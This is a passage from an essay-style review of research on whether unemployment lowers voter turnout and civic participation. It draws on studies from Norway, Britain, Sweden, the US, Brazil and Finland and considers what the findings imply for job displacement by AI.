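In Grøtting's Norwegian data, the turnout gap shrinks as the comparison becomes fairer. Turnout was 14.3 percentage points lower among the unemployed than among others. The gap fell to 3.1 points when she compared people of similar age, sex, education, income, immigrant background and place of residence. When she compared the same people at different times, turnout was 2.5 points higher when they were unemployed, or 2.1 points higher, as mentioned earlier, after she accounted for past unemployment. People who became unemployed by a later election had already been voting less than others.

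Azzollini (2021), in *The Scar Effects of Unemployment on Electoral Participation*, reported a much larger effect, which has had more publicity. He used surveys of 78,718 people in 26 countries, nearly all European, to study people who had been unemployed in the past. He estimated that 85 percent of people with no more than three months of past unemployment voted, compared with 76 percent of those who had once been unemployed for over a year. The University of Oxford's press release, *Previous unemployment influences voter turnout, says Oxford study*, calls this a 9 percent reduction, but it is nine percentage points, or about 11 percent in relative terms.

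Nine points is probably too high an estimate of the effect of unemployment on turnout. Azzollini's model estimates the odds of voting, which are the chance of voting divided by the chance of not voting. With income, education, class, age and current job status held constant, a year or more of past unemployment multiplies those odds by 0.871. If turnout is 85 percent, the odds are about 5.7. Multiplying them by 0.871 gives about 5.0, or a turnout of 83 percent, which is a gap of about two points. The multiplier is almost the same, 0.872, for people who had been out of work for three months to a year, yet their published turnout is three points higher than the long-term group's. The nine points therefore seem to include some differences in class, income and education that the model should have removed.

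The same survey includes people who are out of paid work for other reasons, and being without a paid job evidently doesn't affect everyone's voting in the same way. Other things being equal, people doing housework or community service were about as likely to vote as people with jobs. The odds of voting were about a fifth lower for people who were unemployed or inactive at the time than for people with jobs, and 16 percent lower for retired people.

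The press release adds that the gap grows to 13 percent where unemployment is low and shrinks to 6 percent where it is high. These numbers aren't comparable, because the 13 comes from a comparison of large regions, such as Bavaria, and the 6 from a comparison of countries. In Azzollini's figures, the gap falls from 13.5 points in the large regions with the lowest unemployment to 4.7 in those with the highest, and from 11.2 to 5.9 points across countries. His odds ratios again imply smaller gaps, of roughly five points in regions with very little unemployment and zero once unemployment reaches about 15 percent.

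Both sets of figures suggest that past unemployment lowers turnout less where many others are out of work, much as the British studies found for unemployment and well-being. Azzollini thinks this is because people feel less ashamed and are more inclined to blame the government. In *Beyond Opportunity Costs* (2018), Aytaç, Rau and Stokes also found a weaker effect in the United States when unemployment was high. But Azzollini cites a comparison of European countries by Marx and Nguyen that found the opposite. Countries with high unemployment may also have less generous benefits, which could outweigh any reduction in shame.

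The university's press release goes further and quotes Azzollini as saying that "it's the amount of stigma felt, rather than the actual hardship" that affects turnout most. His study can't show this because it didn't measure stigma. He inferred stigma from the regional pattern, which would look the same if, for example, parties campaigned harder for unemployed people's votes in regions where more people were unemployed.

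### Why do studies that follow the same people disagree?

In Britain, *Doubly disadvantaged*, also by Azzollini, found that turnout fell by two to three percentage points, depending on the method. In *Unemployment, workplace socialization, and electoral participation*, Österman and Brännlund (2023) used Swedish register data covering nine elections between 1970 and 2018. They found modest drops in turnout both for unemployment in general and for the loss of a relatively well-paid job.

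*Does high unemployment mobilize the unemployed?* (Österman and Lindgren, 2023), another Swedish study, used register data from 1991 to 2014. It relied mainly on differences in unemployment risk between occupations and over time, which reduces the selection effect. Grøtting's review of the research lists it among the studies that still found lower turnout after comparing the same people at different times.

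Norway and Sweden have much in common, so Grøtting checked whether her more precise data explained why her result differed from Österman and Brännlund's. Their registers didn't show who was unemployed in the month of the election, so they counted people as unemployed on election day if they had registered as unemployed that year up to November, had no income from work in November, and were not students. When Grøtting applied this rule in Norway, 36 percent of those it classed as unemployed had jobs in the election month, and it missed 22 percent of those who were unemployed. Using the rule also lowered her estimate from 2.5 points to 0.9.

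Imprecise data can therefore make a rise in turnout look much smaller, but they did not make the Norwegian rise look like a fall, so some of the difference between the countries is probably real. Grøtting suggests that Norway's relatively generous unemployment benefits may reduce the harm of losing a job, while Sweden's union-run insurance has become less generous. This would fit Fryer's view that unemployment harms people mainly by making them poor and insecure, but a comparison of two or three countries can't establish it.

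The British and Norwegian studies also measure different things. *Doubly disadvantaged* counts people as affected from their first recorded spell of unemployment onwards, even if they have since been back at work for ten years. Grøtting's main estimate is for people who were out of work at the time of the election. She reports that the British study found no immediate effect of becoming unemployed in an election year, so the results differ most clearly on later effects. In Norway, past unemployment still raised turnout slightly for up to two years and then made no difference.

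Norwegians were 1.1 percentage points more likely to vote if their unemployment lasted into the election month than if it fell only within the three months before. Having more free time might explain such a sudden jump. In a survey after the 2019 election, half of the Norwegians who had not voted said they didn't have time. An immediate interest in what the next government does about benefits and jobs might also explain the jump, but a gradual change in political outlook would not.

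In Norway, one to four months of unemployment in the year before an election raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points, and five months or more raised it by about twice as much. This is the opposite of what we would expect if repeated failure to find work made people give up on politics.

But Grøtting's data may miss the people who matter most to the withdrawal claim, those who have stopped looking for work. People count as unemployed only while they are registered with the employment service, and Grøtting acknowledges that the data may treat those who give up looking as if they had found jobs. Suppose a former printer votes while he is applying for jobs, then gives up on both the job search and politics. The data would show that he stopped voting after his unemployment ended. If enough people did the same, unemployment would seem to encourage voting even though long-term joblessness had made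 people withdraw.

### Why young people stop voting more easily

The British average conceals a large difference by age. In one of the methods used in *Doubly disadvantaged*, which matches people who have been unemployed with similar people who have not, the results were:

| Age | Change in turnout after unemployment |
|---|---|
| 18–25 | −8.2 points |
| 36–55 | −2.6 points |
| 56–65 | no clear effect |

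In a stricter model, which allows each person's turnout to follow its own trend with age, turnout fell by seven points among people up to age 35, with no clear effect at older ages. In Sweden, the fall also disappears among people in their forties. Norway is again an exception, because being out of work at election time raised turnout about equally for people under and over 40.

The usual explanation is habit. A 50-year-old who has always voted will probably vote in the next election with or without a job, while a 20-year-old's first few elections help determine whether he becomes a voter at all. In Britain, the effect on people under 35 lasted up to five years after their first spell of unemployment. *Doubly disadvantaged* also cites German research by Emmenegger and colleagues in which people who had been unemployed before age 30 were still less likely to vote at 40.

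This matters for AI because companies can automate entry-level work without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners. The people affected would be those with the weakest voting habits. Even so, most young people who voted before would still vote after an eight-point drop. The cause is also harder to identify at that age. Someone who becomes unemployed at 20 may have left school early or moved away from home at about the same time, and there are few earlier survey responses from which to estimate how often that person would otherwise have voted.

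### When a whole area loses jobs

Unlike the British and Swedish panels, American studies of whole counties mostly find higher turnout when the economy is worse. *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer*, by Burden and Wichowsky (2014), found that more people voted where unemployment was higher, and argued that a worsening economy leads worried citizens to look for remedies. *Employment, Wages, and Voter Turnout*, by Charles and Stephens, found that when employment and wages rose, fewer people voted for state governor, though turnout in presidential elections did not change. A larger share of presidential voters also left the vote for the House of Representatives blank when employment and wages rose.

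Charles and Stephens think this happens because people with less free time follow the news less. That matters little in a presidential race, which almost everyone hears about, but much more in a race for governor. They also found that individual Americans used the media less and knew less about politics when they worked more. If this explanation is right, people who lose their jobs should become better informed. When Americans worked less, they spent much of the extra time watching television, which does carry news.

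The villagers of Marienthal stopped reading newspapers even though they had more free time than ever. The American studies cover ordinary ups and downs in employment, when most people who are out of work can expect to find another job. Those studies may be a poor guide to places like Marienthal, where nearly all the work has gone.

County totals also can't show who is voting more. If a large employer dismisses 500 people in a county of 50,000, turnout could rise because the 500 are demanding help, or because thousands of others fear being next, even if the 500 vote less. Azzollini's European data may show this second pattern. People with past unemployment voted less than their neighbours, yet turnout was nearly three points higher in regions with very high unemployment than in those with very low unemployment. He considers the regional effect weak, but if it is real, higher turnout among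 people who still have jobs could offset some of the withdrawal among those who don't.

### Clubs, petitions and parties

Voting takes perhaps an hour every year or two, so it is one of the last things a discouraged person would need to drop. Running a youth club or a tenants' association takes time every week, and other members soon notice when someone stops coming.

The best evidence on such groups comes from *Job Displacement and Social Participation* (2008), by the sociologists Jennie Brand and Sarah Burgard. They used a study that followed 1957 graduates of Wisconsin high schools for more than 45 years. According to the University of Michigan's *Burgard and Brand's work finds social toll for job layoffs*, they looked at six forms of involvement among 4,373 people. Those who lost a job involuntarily in their prime earning years were less likely to take part afterwards, and the difference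 lasted. Pacific Standard's *Lose Your Job, Lose Contact With Your Community* puts the drop at 35 percent after even one layoff. If 40 out of 100 people would otherwise have belonged to a group, a 35 percent drop would leave 26.

This effect is much larger than any the panel studies found for voting, but it is less certain because Brand and Burgard compared people who had lost jobs with others who had not. They could use the long record of each person's life to adjust for many earlier differences, such as education and measured intelligence, but not for everything. Their subjects also belonged to a generation of Americans that was unusually keen on joining groups, so the effect may be smaller among people who have fewer memberships to give up when they lose their jobs.

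Workers who lost their jobs shortly before retirement did not take part less. This fits the earlier evidence that retired people escape the stigma of unemployment, since these workers were close to the age when people are no longer expected to work.

In *Unemployment, workplace democracy and political participation*, Adman analysed interviews with 1,460 people in Sweden in 1997. Unemployed people were less likely to vote, to contact politicians or officials, and to take part in what Adman calls manifestations, such as signing a petition. These differences shrank but did not disappear when he accounted for social and economic background. Unemployment had no effect on activity in political parties, including attending meetings and holding office, which is encouraging because parties choose the candidates people can vote for.

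Adman notes that most earlier studies, mainly from the United States but also from Britain and Denmark, found no effect after controlling for people's backgrounds. He thinks they found none partly because they combined different activities into a single score. However, his own results come from comparing different people, and the panel studies of turnout show that such comparisons can be misleading.

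### Demoralized, short of money, or out of touch?

The withdrawal claim also needs people to take part less *because* they are demoralized, and most of the studies did not measure this:

| Study | Result | Possible reasons it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Azzollini | Europe: lower turnout after past unemployment | Income, but not shame or confidence |
| *Doubly disadvantaged* | Britain: lower turnout, mainly among the young | None directly |
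| Österman and Brännlund | Sweden: slightly lower turnout, mainly among the young | Whether former colleagues voted |
| Grøtting | Norway: slightly higher turnout | None directly |
| Charles and Stephens | US: fewer votes for governor when employment and wages rise | Media use and political knowledge |
| Adman | Sweden: less voting, contacting and petitioning | Money, skills, social ties, political interest and efficacy |
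| *Job Displacement and Social Participation* | US: less involvement in groups | Economic and psychological decline |

Researchers who expect people to withdraw from politics after losing a job usually attribute it to lower political efficacy, the belief that one can understand politics and make a difference by taking part. For example, a bookkeeper who has lost her job may say nothing when the council proposes to close a library because she thinks she isn't clever enough to argue with councillors, which is close to demoralization. She may also stay silent because she thinks the council never listens to people like her, which could be an accurate view of her lost leverage.

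Unemployment seems to affect how people think about politics. Azzollini cites Marx and Nguyen, who found that unemployed Europeans had less confidence in their ability to influence politics, though the effect was smaller in countries with less inequality and more generous welfare. He also cites Giustozzi and Gangl, who found that unemployment permanently lowered trust in parliament, partly because people became dissatisfied with their lives and had trouble paying their bills. Emmenegger and colleagues found that Germans who had been unemployed when young were less interested in politics.

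None of this shows that lower confidence, trust or interest makes people stop taking part. Adman tested whether it does, using a theory from *Voice and Equality* (1995) by Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady. They argued that people stay out of politics because they can't take part, because they don't want to, or because nobody asked. People who can't take part lack time, money or civic skills, such as speaking in public or running a meeting. Those who don't want to lack interest, knowledge, a party they support, or the sense that they can influence politics.

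If unemployed people vote less because they are poorer, the gap should shrink when researchers compare people with the same income. Researchers can test for loss of interest in the same way, by comparing people who are equally interested in politics. Adman found that money, membership of organizations and requests from other people to take part explained most of the drop in voting and contacting officials. Motivation explained little, even though the unemployed were less confident that they could influence politics. They had also become more dissatisfied with their working lives, which made them somewhat more active, but not enough to offset the drop.

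Adman's comparison is the most direct evidence in voting research against the withdrawal claim, but demoralization may be what cuts people off from others. Someone ashamed of being unemployed might avoid his old friends, and then nobody would ask him to a meeting. In the comparison, his absence would appear to result from the lack of an invitation, although shame was the reason nobody invited him.

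Brand and Burgard's results make that less likely. They found that psychological decline and a worse economic position each explained very little of the fall in group involvement. Brand suggests instead that people feel the "social contract has been violated" and become "less likely to reciprocate". That would also be a psychological change, but feeling cheated is different from believing that one is incompetent or that effort is useless.

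The evidence for the other explanations is mixed. In Azzollini's survey, income accounted for 26 percent of the link between past unemployment and turnout among people who had been out of work for over a year, and 13 percent among those who had been out of work for less time. Moving house could matter in the United States, where people who move usually have to register to vote again, but Norway and Sweden put voters on the electoral roll automatically. Charles and Stephens concluded that temporary migration could not fully explain their results.

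Losing touch with colleagues is a more promising explanation, though one study's results point against it. Carlsson and Finseraas (2024), in *Workplace Peer Effects in Turnout*, point out that people see their colleagues often and care what they think. If that pressure keeps people voting, turnout should fall most among those who leave the most politically active colleagues. Österman and Brännlund found that turnout fell less among people from workplaces where most colleagues voted, but Grøtting notes that the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, a habit that people learn at work and then keep would explain it better than pressure that ends with the job.

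A habit of that kind would protect people who have already worked for some years, but not those who never get a first job. The same could be true of civic skills. An office worker who presents a budget every month is practising a skill she could use at a public meeting, and Verba, Schlozman and Brady found that Americans who did such things at work were more active in politics. But when Adman followed more than a thousand Swedes for two years, people who took part more in meetings and decisions at work did not become more politically active. If practising at work adds so little over two years, losing the practice probably does little harm over the same period. The workers in his study had mostly learned to speak up long before, at school or in earlier jobs, so his results can't show what would happen to people who never had the chance.

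## When does job loss lead to anger and action instead?

Whether job loss makes people angry enough to act seems to depend less on how much they suffer than on whom they blame. A woman who thinks she lost her job because she wasn't good enough has nobody to complain to, but if she thinks the government let it happen, she has a reason to vote against it.

The most detailed evidence comes from Aytaç and colleagues, who analysed a large American government survey that asks people after national elections whether they voted. The data covered twenty elections between 1974 and 2014, with about 112,000 interviews for each. In eighteen of those elections, unemployed people were significantly less likely to report voting than employed people of similar age, race and income.

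In some years, however, the turnout gap shrank the longer people had been out of work. In 1982, when unemployment was higher than in any other election year in the data, losing a job lowered turnout by 7.6 percentage points. In 2000, when unemployment was lowest, the drop was almost the same, at 7.0 points. But in 1982, people who had been out of work for eleven to fourteen weeks were 3.8 points more likely to vote than those who had been out of work for up to four weeks, making up about half of the loss. In 2000 the difference was only 1.1 points and could have been due to chance. With three exceptions, turnout recovered in this way only when unemployment was above 5.7 percent. High unemployment seems to have helped people return to voting, although it didn't reduce the initial drop in turnout.

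Aytaç and colleagues attribute this to what people hear during campaigns. Those who lose a job while most others keep theirs tend to blame themselves, and the resulting guilt and sadness make them withdraw. When unemployment is high, candidates challenging the government have good reason to talk about it. Bill Clinton said "jobs" thirteen times when he accepted his party's nomination in 1992, with unemployment at about 7.5 percent. Four years later it was well under 6 percent, and his challenger Bob Dole said "jobs" twice and never mentioned unemployment. People are most likely to get angry about a misfortune if they think it is undeserved, somebody caused it on purpose, and they can do something about it. A challenger can persuade unemployed people of all three, and the longer they are out of work during the campaign, the more of the challenger's speeches they hear.

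In October 2016, about three weeks before the presidential election, Aytaç and colleagues tested this explanation on 706 unemployed Americans. A randomly chosen third read nothing, another third read a short news story about an unemployed woman struggling to find work, and the rest read the same story followed by a text that held politicians responsible for unemployment. The story alone made people feel less guilty, but no more inclined to vote. The text about politicians made people angrier and raised their intention to vote by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and by about half a point among those who had not voted in 2012. In a pilot study, the text had no effect on 810 people with jobs.

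The experiment measured what people intended to do just after reading, which may differ from what they did on election day. The text about politicians also made people feel somewhat guiltier, which the theory does not predict. The survey compares different people, so a good deal of the gap of about seven points is probably due to selection, and it includes only those still looking for work. It also shows people recovering over a few months, which is little evidence about anyone who has been out of work for five years.

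### Time, company or blame?

Steven Rosenstone, who first noticed the recovery in data from 1974, thought that newly unemployed people were too busy claiming benefits and reorganizing their lives to think about politics, and that their interest returned once they had settled down. But settling down should take about as long in good years as in bad ones, so it can't explain why turnout recovers mainly when unemployment is high. It's also doubtful that these people were too busy, since losing a full-time job frees about forty hours a week.

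Incantalupo (2012) argued that people's response to job loss depends on how many others share their hardship. He compared Americans who lost a job in the four weeks before an election with those who lost one in the four weeks after it. This reduces the selection effect, because everyone in the comparison lost a job at about the same time. Job loss lowered turnout in states with low unemployment and raised it in states with high unemployment. People who had quit their jobs showed no such pattern, although they had also gained free time. Incantalupo concluded that people see losing a job as a personal problem when it is rare, and as a problem for the government when it is common.

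Incantalupo's results conflict with those of Aytaç and colleagues, who found that people who had just lost their jobs voted less even in 1982. Selection could explain much of the difference, since their study compared the unemployed with everyone who had a job, including many who were never likely to lose it. If Incantalupo is right, unemployed people can also become more willing to vote within four weeks, without months of campaign speeches.

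The 2016 experiment supports blame slightly more than shared hardship as an explanation. However, a story about one struggling woman is a poor substitute for living in a state where everybody knows several people out of work, and Aytaç and colleagues accept that shared hardship may also matter. Neither explanation fits Norway, where Grøtting found that unemployed people voted slightly more even though unemployment was fairly low.

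This disagreement affects whether mass displacement by AI would bring people to the polls on its own. It would if sharing a hardship is enough to make people vote. If they also need to hear whom to blame, turnout would rise only if someone with an audience wanted to tell them.

### Unemployed movements in the 1930s

Some people organized during the Great Depression even after years without work. Jarrow, a shipbuilding town in north-east England, had lost the one employer it depended on, as Marienthal had. In October 1936 about 200 of its men walked nearly 300 miles to London with a petition asking for work. The town council backed the march, and the local member of parliament, Ellen Wilkinson, walked part of the way. The prime minister refused to meet the marchers, and they gained very little.

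Other protests achieved more. Early in 1935, the British government introduced new benefit scales that cut many unemployed families' payments. Huge crowds protested, especially in South Wales, and ministers suspended the cuts within weeks. In the United States, groups of unemployed people blocked evictions. In 1932 some 20,000 First World War veterans, many of them jobless, camped in Washington to demand early payment of a bonus. The army drove them out with tear gas, but in 1936 Congress agreed to pay it early.

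These protests are good evidence that long unemployment does not make everyone apathetic, but they don't show that most unemployed people were active. Britain's National Unemployed Workers' Movement, which organized the largest hunger marches, never enrolled more than a small share of the unemployed. Its leaders were mostly Communists, who already had a view about who was to blame and had experience running meetings. The Jarrow marchers had their town council's support, and the veterans had served together. But people in Marienthal also had a party and a union, so having organizations was evidently not enough to lead people to protest.

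The protests were most successful when they asked for something that one authority could grant. A minister can reverse a benefit cut in a day but can't easily bring back a shipyard, or a profession whose work AI now does better. The British and American governments of the 1930s also still needed workers and soldiers. The same protests might achieve less against a government that needed neither.

### Why laid-off Brazilians enter politics

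People may also become more active for reasons that have little to do with anger. For *Job Loss and Political Entry*, Barros and Schmeißer (2025) studied 944,214 Brazilians who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2009 and 2011. They matched each of them with a similar worker who kept a job that year, and followed both groups through the local elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The laid-off workers became more active in several ways:

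| Activity | Comparable workers, per four-year election period | Increase after a layoff |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a political party | 1.41% | 12% |
| Running for local council | 0.23% | 18% |
| Donating to a candidate | about 0.27% | 18% |

The effect on candidacies grew from 6 percent at the first election to 28 percent two elections later. If long exposure to a worse job market had demoralized these workers, the effect should have faded.

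Out of 10,000 laid-off workers, only about 18 more joined a party in each election period and about four more ran for the council. Even a few extra candidates could matter, because Brazilian councillors monitor the mayor and approve the budget. But many of the other workers could have lost interest in politics at the same time. This would not show up in turnout, because most Brazilian adults must vote by law.

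Barros and Schmeißer think that most of the laid-off workers who entered politics were looking for a new career. Councillors earn about two and a half times the average local wage, need to attend only about four days a month, and can keep another job. Winning parties also often reward their supporters with public jobs. Layoffs increased candidacies most where councillors' pay was highest and among workers who could expect to lose the most income. Those who could expect to lose the least were no more likely to run than before. Laid-off workers' membership of the sitting mayor's party rose by 24 percent, compared with 12 percent for other parties. Joining the mayor's party makes more sense for people who want a job than for people who blame the mayor.

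Unemployment benefits made some laid-off workers even more likely to enter politics. Brazilians can claim benefits again only if at least 16 months have passed since the layoff for which they last claimed, so Barros and Schmeißer compared workers just above and just below that limit. Among people with at least twelve years of education, being eligible made them 6 percent more likely to join a party and 13 percent more likely to run for the council. Eligibility had no clear effect on people with less education. Benefits probably increased participation by giving people more time before they had to take another job.

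The people who ran because of a layoff were also unusually capable. They averaged 12.0 years of education, compared with 10.9 for those who would have run anyway, and had earned more in their previous jobs. They were also younger and more often women. When local employment fell, voters elected better-educated councillors too. The withdrawal claim predicts the opposite. If AI put many lawyers and accountants out of work, some might well go into politics and be good at checking budgets.

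However, their motive might not last if most paid work disappeared. The number of council seats is fixed, so extra candidates would mostly compete with each other. Governments could also automate the public jobs that Brazilian parties give their supporters as rewards.

### Fear of decline and populist parties

The threat of automation has changed how people vote in Western Europe. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found that people in jobs more exposed to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after accounting for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and the effects of globalization. Colantone and Stanig had earlier found a similar shift in regions that faced competition from Chinese imports.

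People who switch parties tend to be more economically secure than people who stop voting. In surveys from eleven West European countries, people in occupations with a high risk of automation were more likely to vote for the radical right if they said they were coping on their income. Those who found it very difficult to live on their income turned away from the main left-wing parties and were most likely to abstain. *Dualization and electoral realignment* describes a similar division between occupations. Unemployment is most common among service workers, who mostly abstain, while the radical right's new voters are mainly manufacturing workers with fairly secure jobs who fear falling behind others.

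In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) studied workers in routine jobs, who make up 25 to 30 percent of the workforce in rich democracies, using surveys that followed the same people over time in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. He found that support for right-wing populists came from a sense of losing one's place in society rather than from unemployment or acute hardship. A bank clerk who still has her job, but sees her occupation shrinking while her neighbours get ahead, is more likely to vote for them than a clerk who lost her job when her branch closed.

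If AI has the same effect, people would be angriest while most of them still had jobs, when strikes and elections could still change something. That weakens the argument that people would give up too early. The danger would come later, as more of the people who had feared losing their jobs lost them and stopped voting.

Some young people might withdraw while others turn to radical politics. A German study co-written by van Staalduinen compared the social position people achieved with an estimate of what they could have expected as children. Those who had fallen short were more likely both to abstain and to vote for radical parties. Graduates whose professions stop hiring because of AI would be in much the same situation, and a survey that reported only their average turnout would miss the ones who had become radical.

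Angry voters keep some influence because politicians who want to stay in office have to respond to them, but they may not get what they need. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation, digitalisation and artificial intelligence in the workplace* summarizes a 2022 review by Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer, who warn that voters may misjudge what is changing the economy and support policies that don't address it. For example, a machinist who was replaced by a robot but blames immigrants may get stricter border controls, which won't stop the factory from buying more robots.

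Voters who fear AI could even help to speed it up. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1.5 million speeches in 33 parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. When radical-right politicians took a clear view of what AI means for work, they called it an opportunity at least 80 percent of the time, about as often as mainstream conservatives did. Like the conservatives, they mostly wanted to promote and invest in it. An office worker who votes for the radical right because she fears automation would then be supporting a party that wants more of it. The party could change its position if enough of its voters objected, but they would first have to connect their fear of automation with AI.

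### Whom would people blame for AI?

So far, few politicians have told voters to blame anyone for what AI does to jobs. Chueri and Törnberg found that well under 1 percent of parliamentary speeches dealt with AI and work, even in 2026. Only radical left parties mainly wanted to restrict AI, and about nine in ten of their speeches with a clear view called it a threat to workers. Social democrats were divided. This may change, because challengers talk about jobs when unemployment is high, and opposition parties were already more likely than governing ones to describe AI as a threat.

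High unemployment is not certain, though. Kurer notes that routine work declined mostly because fewer people entered it and more people left, while many existing workers kept their jobs until they retired. If AI replaces people in the same gradual way, there may be no mass layoff to protest against and no alarming unemployment figure for a challenger to quote. A graduate who has applied for a hundred jobs would see that most adults around him are working and would probably conclude that something is wrong with him. Slow displacement could therefore cause more withdrawal among the people it affects than a sudden crash would.

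Suppose an insurance company replaces its claims staff with an AI system. The staff could blame themselves for not learning to use the software, or they could blame the insurer, the company that built the system, the government or technical progress in general. If they blame the insurer, they can organize a boycott or go to court, but its competitors are probably buying the same system. If they blame the government, they can vote against it. If they blame progress, they have nobody to be angry with and, according to attribution theory, might become helpless without feeling ashamed.

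People may be more inclined to blame other people than software. In one set of scenarios in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated the human's blame for a harmful act at 94 on average and the AI system's at 25. In other scenarios, involving hacking, they put more blame on whoever carried out the attack, whether a person or an AI system. This suggests that the claims staff would be angrier with the manager who dismissed them than with the software. However, a layoff is very different from a crime, and many people would consider it legal and even sensible.

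*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, gives some idea of who would be angriest. Workers who valued their jobs mainly for the pay had the most negative view of AI's political effects overall. But when people expected AI to damage jobs in their own industry, the belief that the political system is "rigged" increased most among those who valued their work for its purpose, company or status. These are also the people who would lose most of what Jahoda thought work provides. Jacobs can't tell whether fear of AI caused their distrust or whether gloomier people expected the worst of both AI and politics. Someone who thinks the system is rigged could also protest or decide that voting is pointless.

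Voters angry about automation can demand a share of the profits it brings. Colantone told Bocconi University that competition from imports ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so there is money to redistribute. The claims staff could campaign for a tax on the insurer's higher profits and might win it.

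## Would an income without a job prevent withdrawal?

Suppose the claims staff won their tax, and it paid each of them their old salary for life. That income would probably spare them much of the distress of unemployment, and a basic income trial in Finland even raised turnout slightly. But no country has ever paid its whole population enough to live on without working. The best available evidence comes from people who lost or gained only some of what a job provides:

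| Group | Paid work | Income | Standing in other people's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people who retire | None before or after | Hardly changes | Probably improves |
| Furloughed workers | Stops for a while | Mostly continues | Mostly unchanged |
| Unemployed people who take a job of a few hours a week | A little | Rises somewhat | Probably improves |
| People in basic income trials | Up to them | Rises, or has fewer conditions | Mostly unchanged |
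| Unemployed people who get a guaranteed job | Starts | Rises | Probably improves |

### Retiring from unemployment

A woman who retires after three years of unemployment still has no job and about as much money as before, but as a pensioner she is no longer expected to work. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) used this change to isolate the effect of being expected to work. It followed people in a German survey from 1984 to 2009. On average, employed people were about as satisfied with their lives after retiring as before, while long-term unemployed people became considerably more satisfied.

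Their summary for VoxEU puts the gain at about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for a typical man living with a partner, and at nearly 0.7 if he had been looking for work. By comparison, getting married adds about 0.2. Women who first became unemployed shortly before retiring gained hardly anything, but those who had been unemployed several times and were still looking for work gained up to 0.9. After retiring, the long-term unemployed were as satisfied as they had been before losing their jobs.

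Hetschko and colleagues conclude that most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment comes from failing to meet the norm that adults should work. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because retirement also ends job applications and gives people a pension for life in place of a benefit that officials can stop. Fryer would expect a secure income to help people even if nobody looked down on them. The larger gain among job seekers could reflect relief from rejection as much as from shame. The comparison also includes only people who did not intend to return to work, so the gain might not extend to a 35-year-old translator whom the government declares retired but who still wants to translate.

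Retirement may also restore some sense of control, though the evidence is thin. Hetschko and colleagues describe a 1987 study by Frese and Mohr of 46 unemployed blue-collar workers. Those who were still unemployed two years later had become more depressed and had less hope of controlling their lives. Those who had retired were less depressed and seemed more hopeful about control, but the difference in hope could have been due to chance.

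Some people take retirement badly. Hills (2026), in *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early*, cites a Swedish study in which retirees were more prone to depression if their self-esteem had depended on doing well at work. He also cites a study of more than 3,000 Chinese retirees in which former leaders of state work units were more depressed than their peers, though less so if they stayed socially engaged. Hills, who used to run The Washington Post, thinks AI will affect ambitious professionals in the same way. Both studies compare retirees with one another, so they suggest who copes worst but don't show that retirement generally makes people depressed.

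Retired people have not withdrawn much from politics. In Azzollini's European survey, they were only slightly less likely to vote than otherwise similar people with jobs. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) describes how older Americans became unusually active in politics as Social Security, the state pension, grew. The pension gave them money, free time and something to defend. Poorer pensioners, who depended on it most, were especially likely to contact officials about it.

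This is encouraging because it means people can live on money from the state and still put pressure on the state. But Campbell's pensioners had spent decades acquiring political habits and skills, and most Americans thought they had earned their pensions. Someone who goes from school straight to a basic income would have neither advantage.

### Furlough and very short hours

In 2020 the British government paid most of the wages of furloughed workers, whose employers had sent them home. Medical Xpress' *Furlough 'stemmed the tide' of poor mental health during UK lockdown* (2020) reports that in April and May these workers were about as likely to be at risk of poor mental health as people still working full-time. People who had lost all paid work were twice as likely to be at risk. *The Impact of Reduced Working Hours and Furlough Policies* (Wang and Kamerāde, 2022) compared people's mental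 health before the pandemic and at its start, and found that furlough and shorter hours protected it only in men.

Furloughed workers lost their routine and the company of their colleagues, two of the latent functions Jahoda thought people needed. Going without them for a few weeks evidently did little harm to people who still had an employer and most of their pay. However, most of these workers expected to go back, and people displaced permanently would find it much harder to treat the loss as an interruption. The lockdown had also disrupted the routines of many people who were still working.

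People also seem to need only a few hours of work a week to feel better. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues) used British surveys from 2009 to 2018 to compare the same people's mental health at different working hours. When unemployed men took a job of eight hours a week or less, their mental health score rose by 1.11 points on a 36-point scale. Unemployed women gained 0.93 points at those hours and between 1.05 and 1.09 at eight to 24 hours. But eight hours did not give every group most of the benefit. For unemployed men, the gain fluctuated as hours increased and reached 2.02 points at 24 to 28 hours. Men who had been neither working nor looking for work showed no clear gain until they worked more than 32 hours.

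Kamerāde and colleagues controlled for household income, so the extra pay probably doesn't explain the result. Time structure is not a convincing explanation either, because an eight-hour-a-week job leaves most of the week empty. People may instead benefit from being able to say they have a job, or from being useful to somebody. But some people may look for a small job because they already feel better, so some of the recovery attributed to the job may have begun before it.

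Kamerāde told the University of Cambridge that if AI leaves too little work for everyone, people should share it, "even if that means we all work much shorter weeks". Her proposal depends on employers still wanting people for some of the work. If an AI system handles every insurance claim more cheaply than a person could, the insurer has no reason to offer anyone even eight hours of claims work a week unless somebody pays it to.

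### Cash

In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month. This was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit, but recipients didn't have to look for work and could keep the money if they found it. They worked about six days a year more than the comparison group. In a survey near the end of the trial, they also reported more satisfaction with their lives, more trust in other people and political institutions, and more confidence that they could influence things. But only 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group took part in the survey, and contented recipients may have been more likely to answer.

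Turnout records avoid that problem. In *Policy Feedback and Voter Turnout*, Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024) found that the Finnish basic income raised turnout by about three percentage points, mainly among people who did not vote regularly. The effect outlasted the payments. They think recipients came to trust politics more and to feel they could influence it because officials had stopped checking up on them. This is the best evidence that an income without a job can reduce withdrawal. The rise is about as large as the fall in turnout that unemployment causes in Britain.

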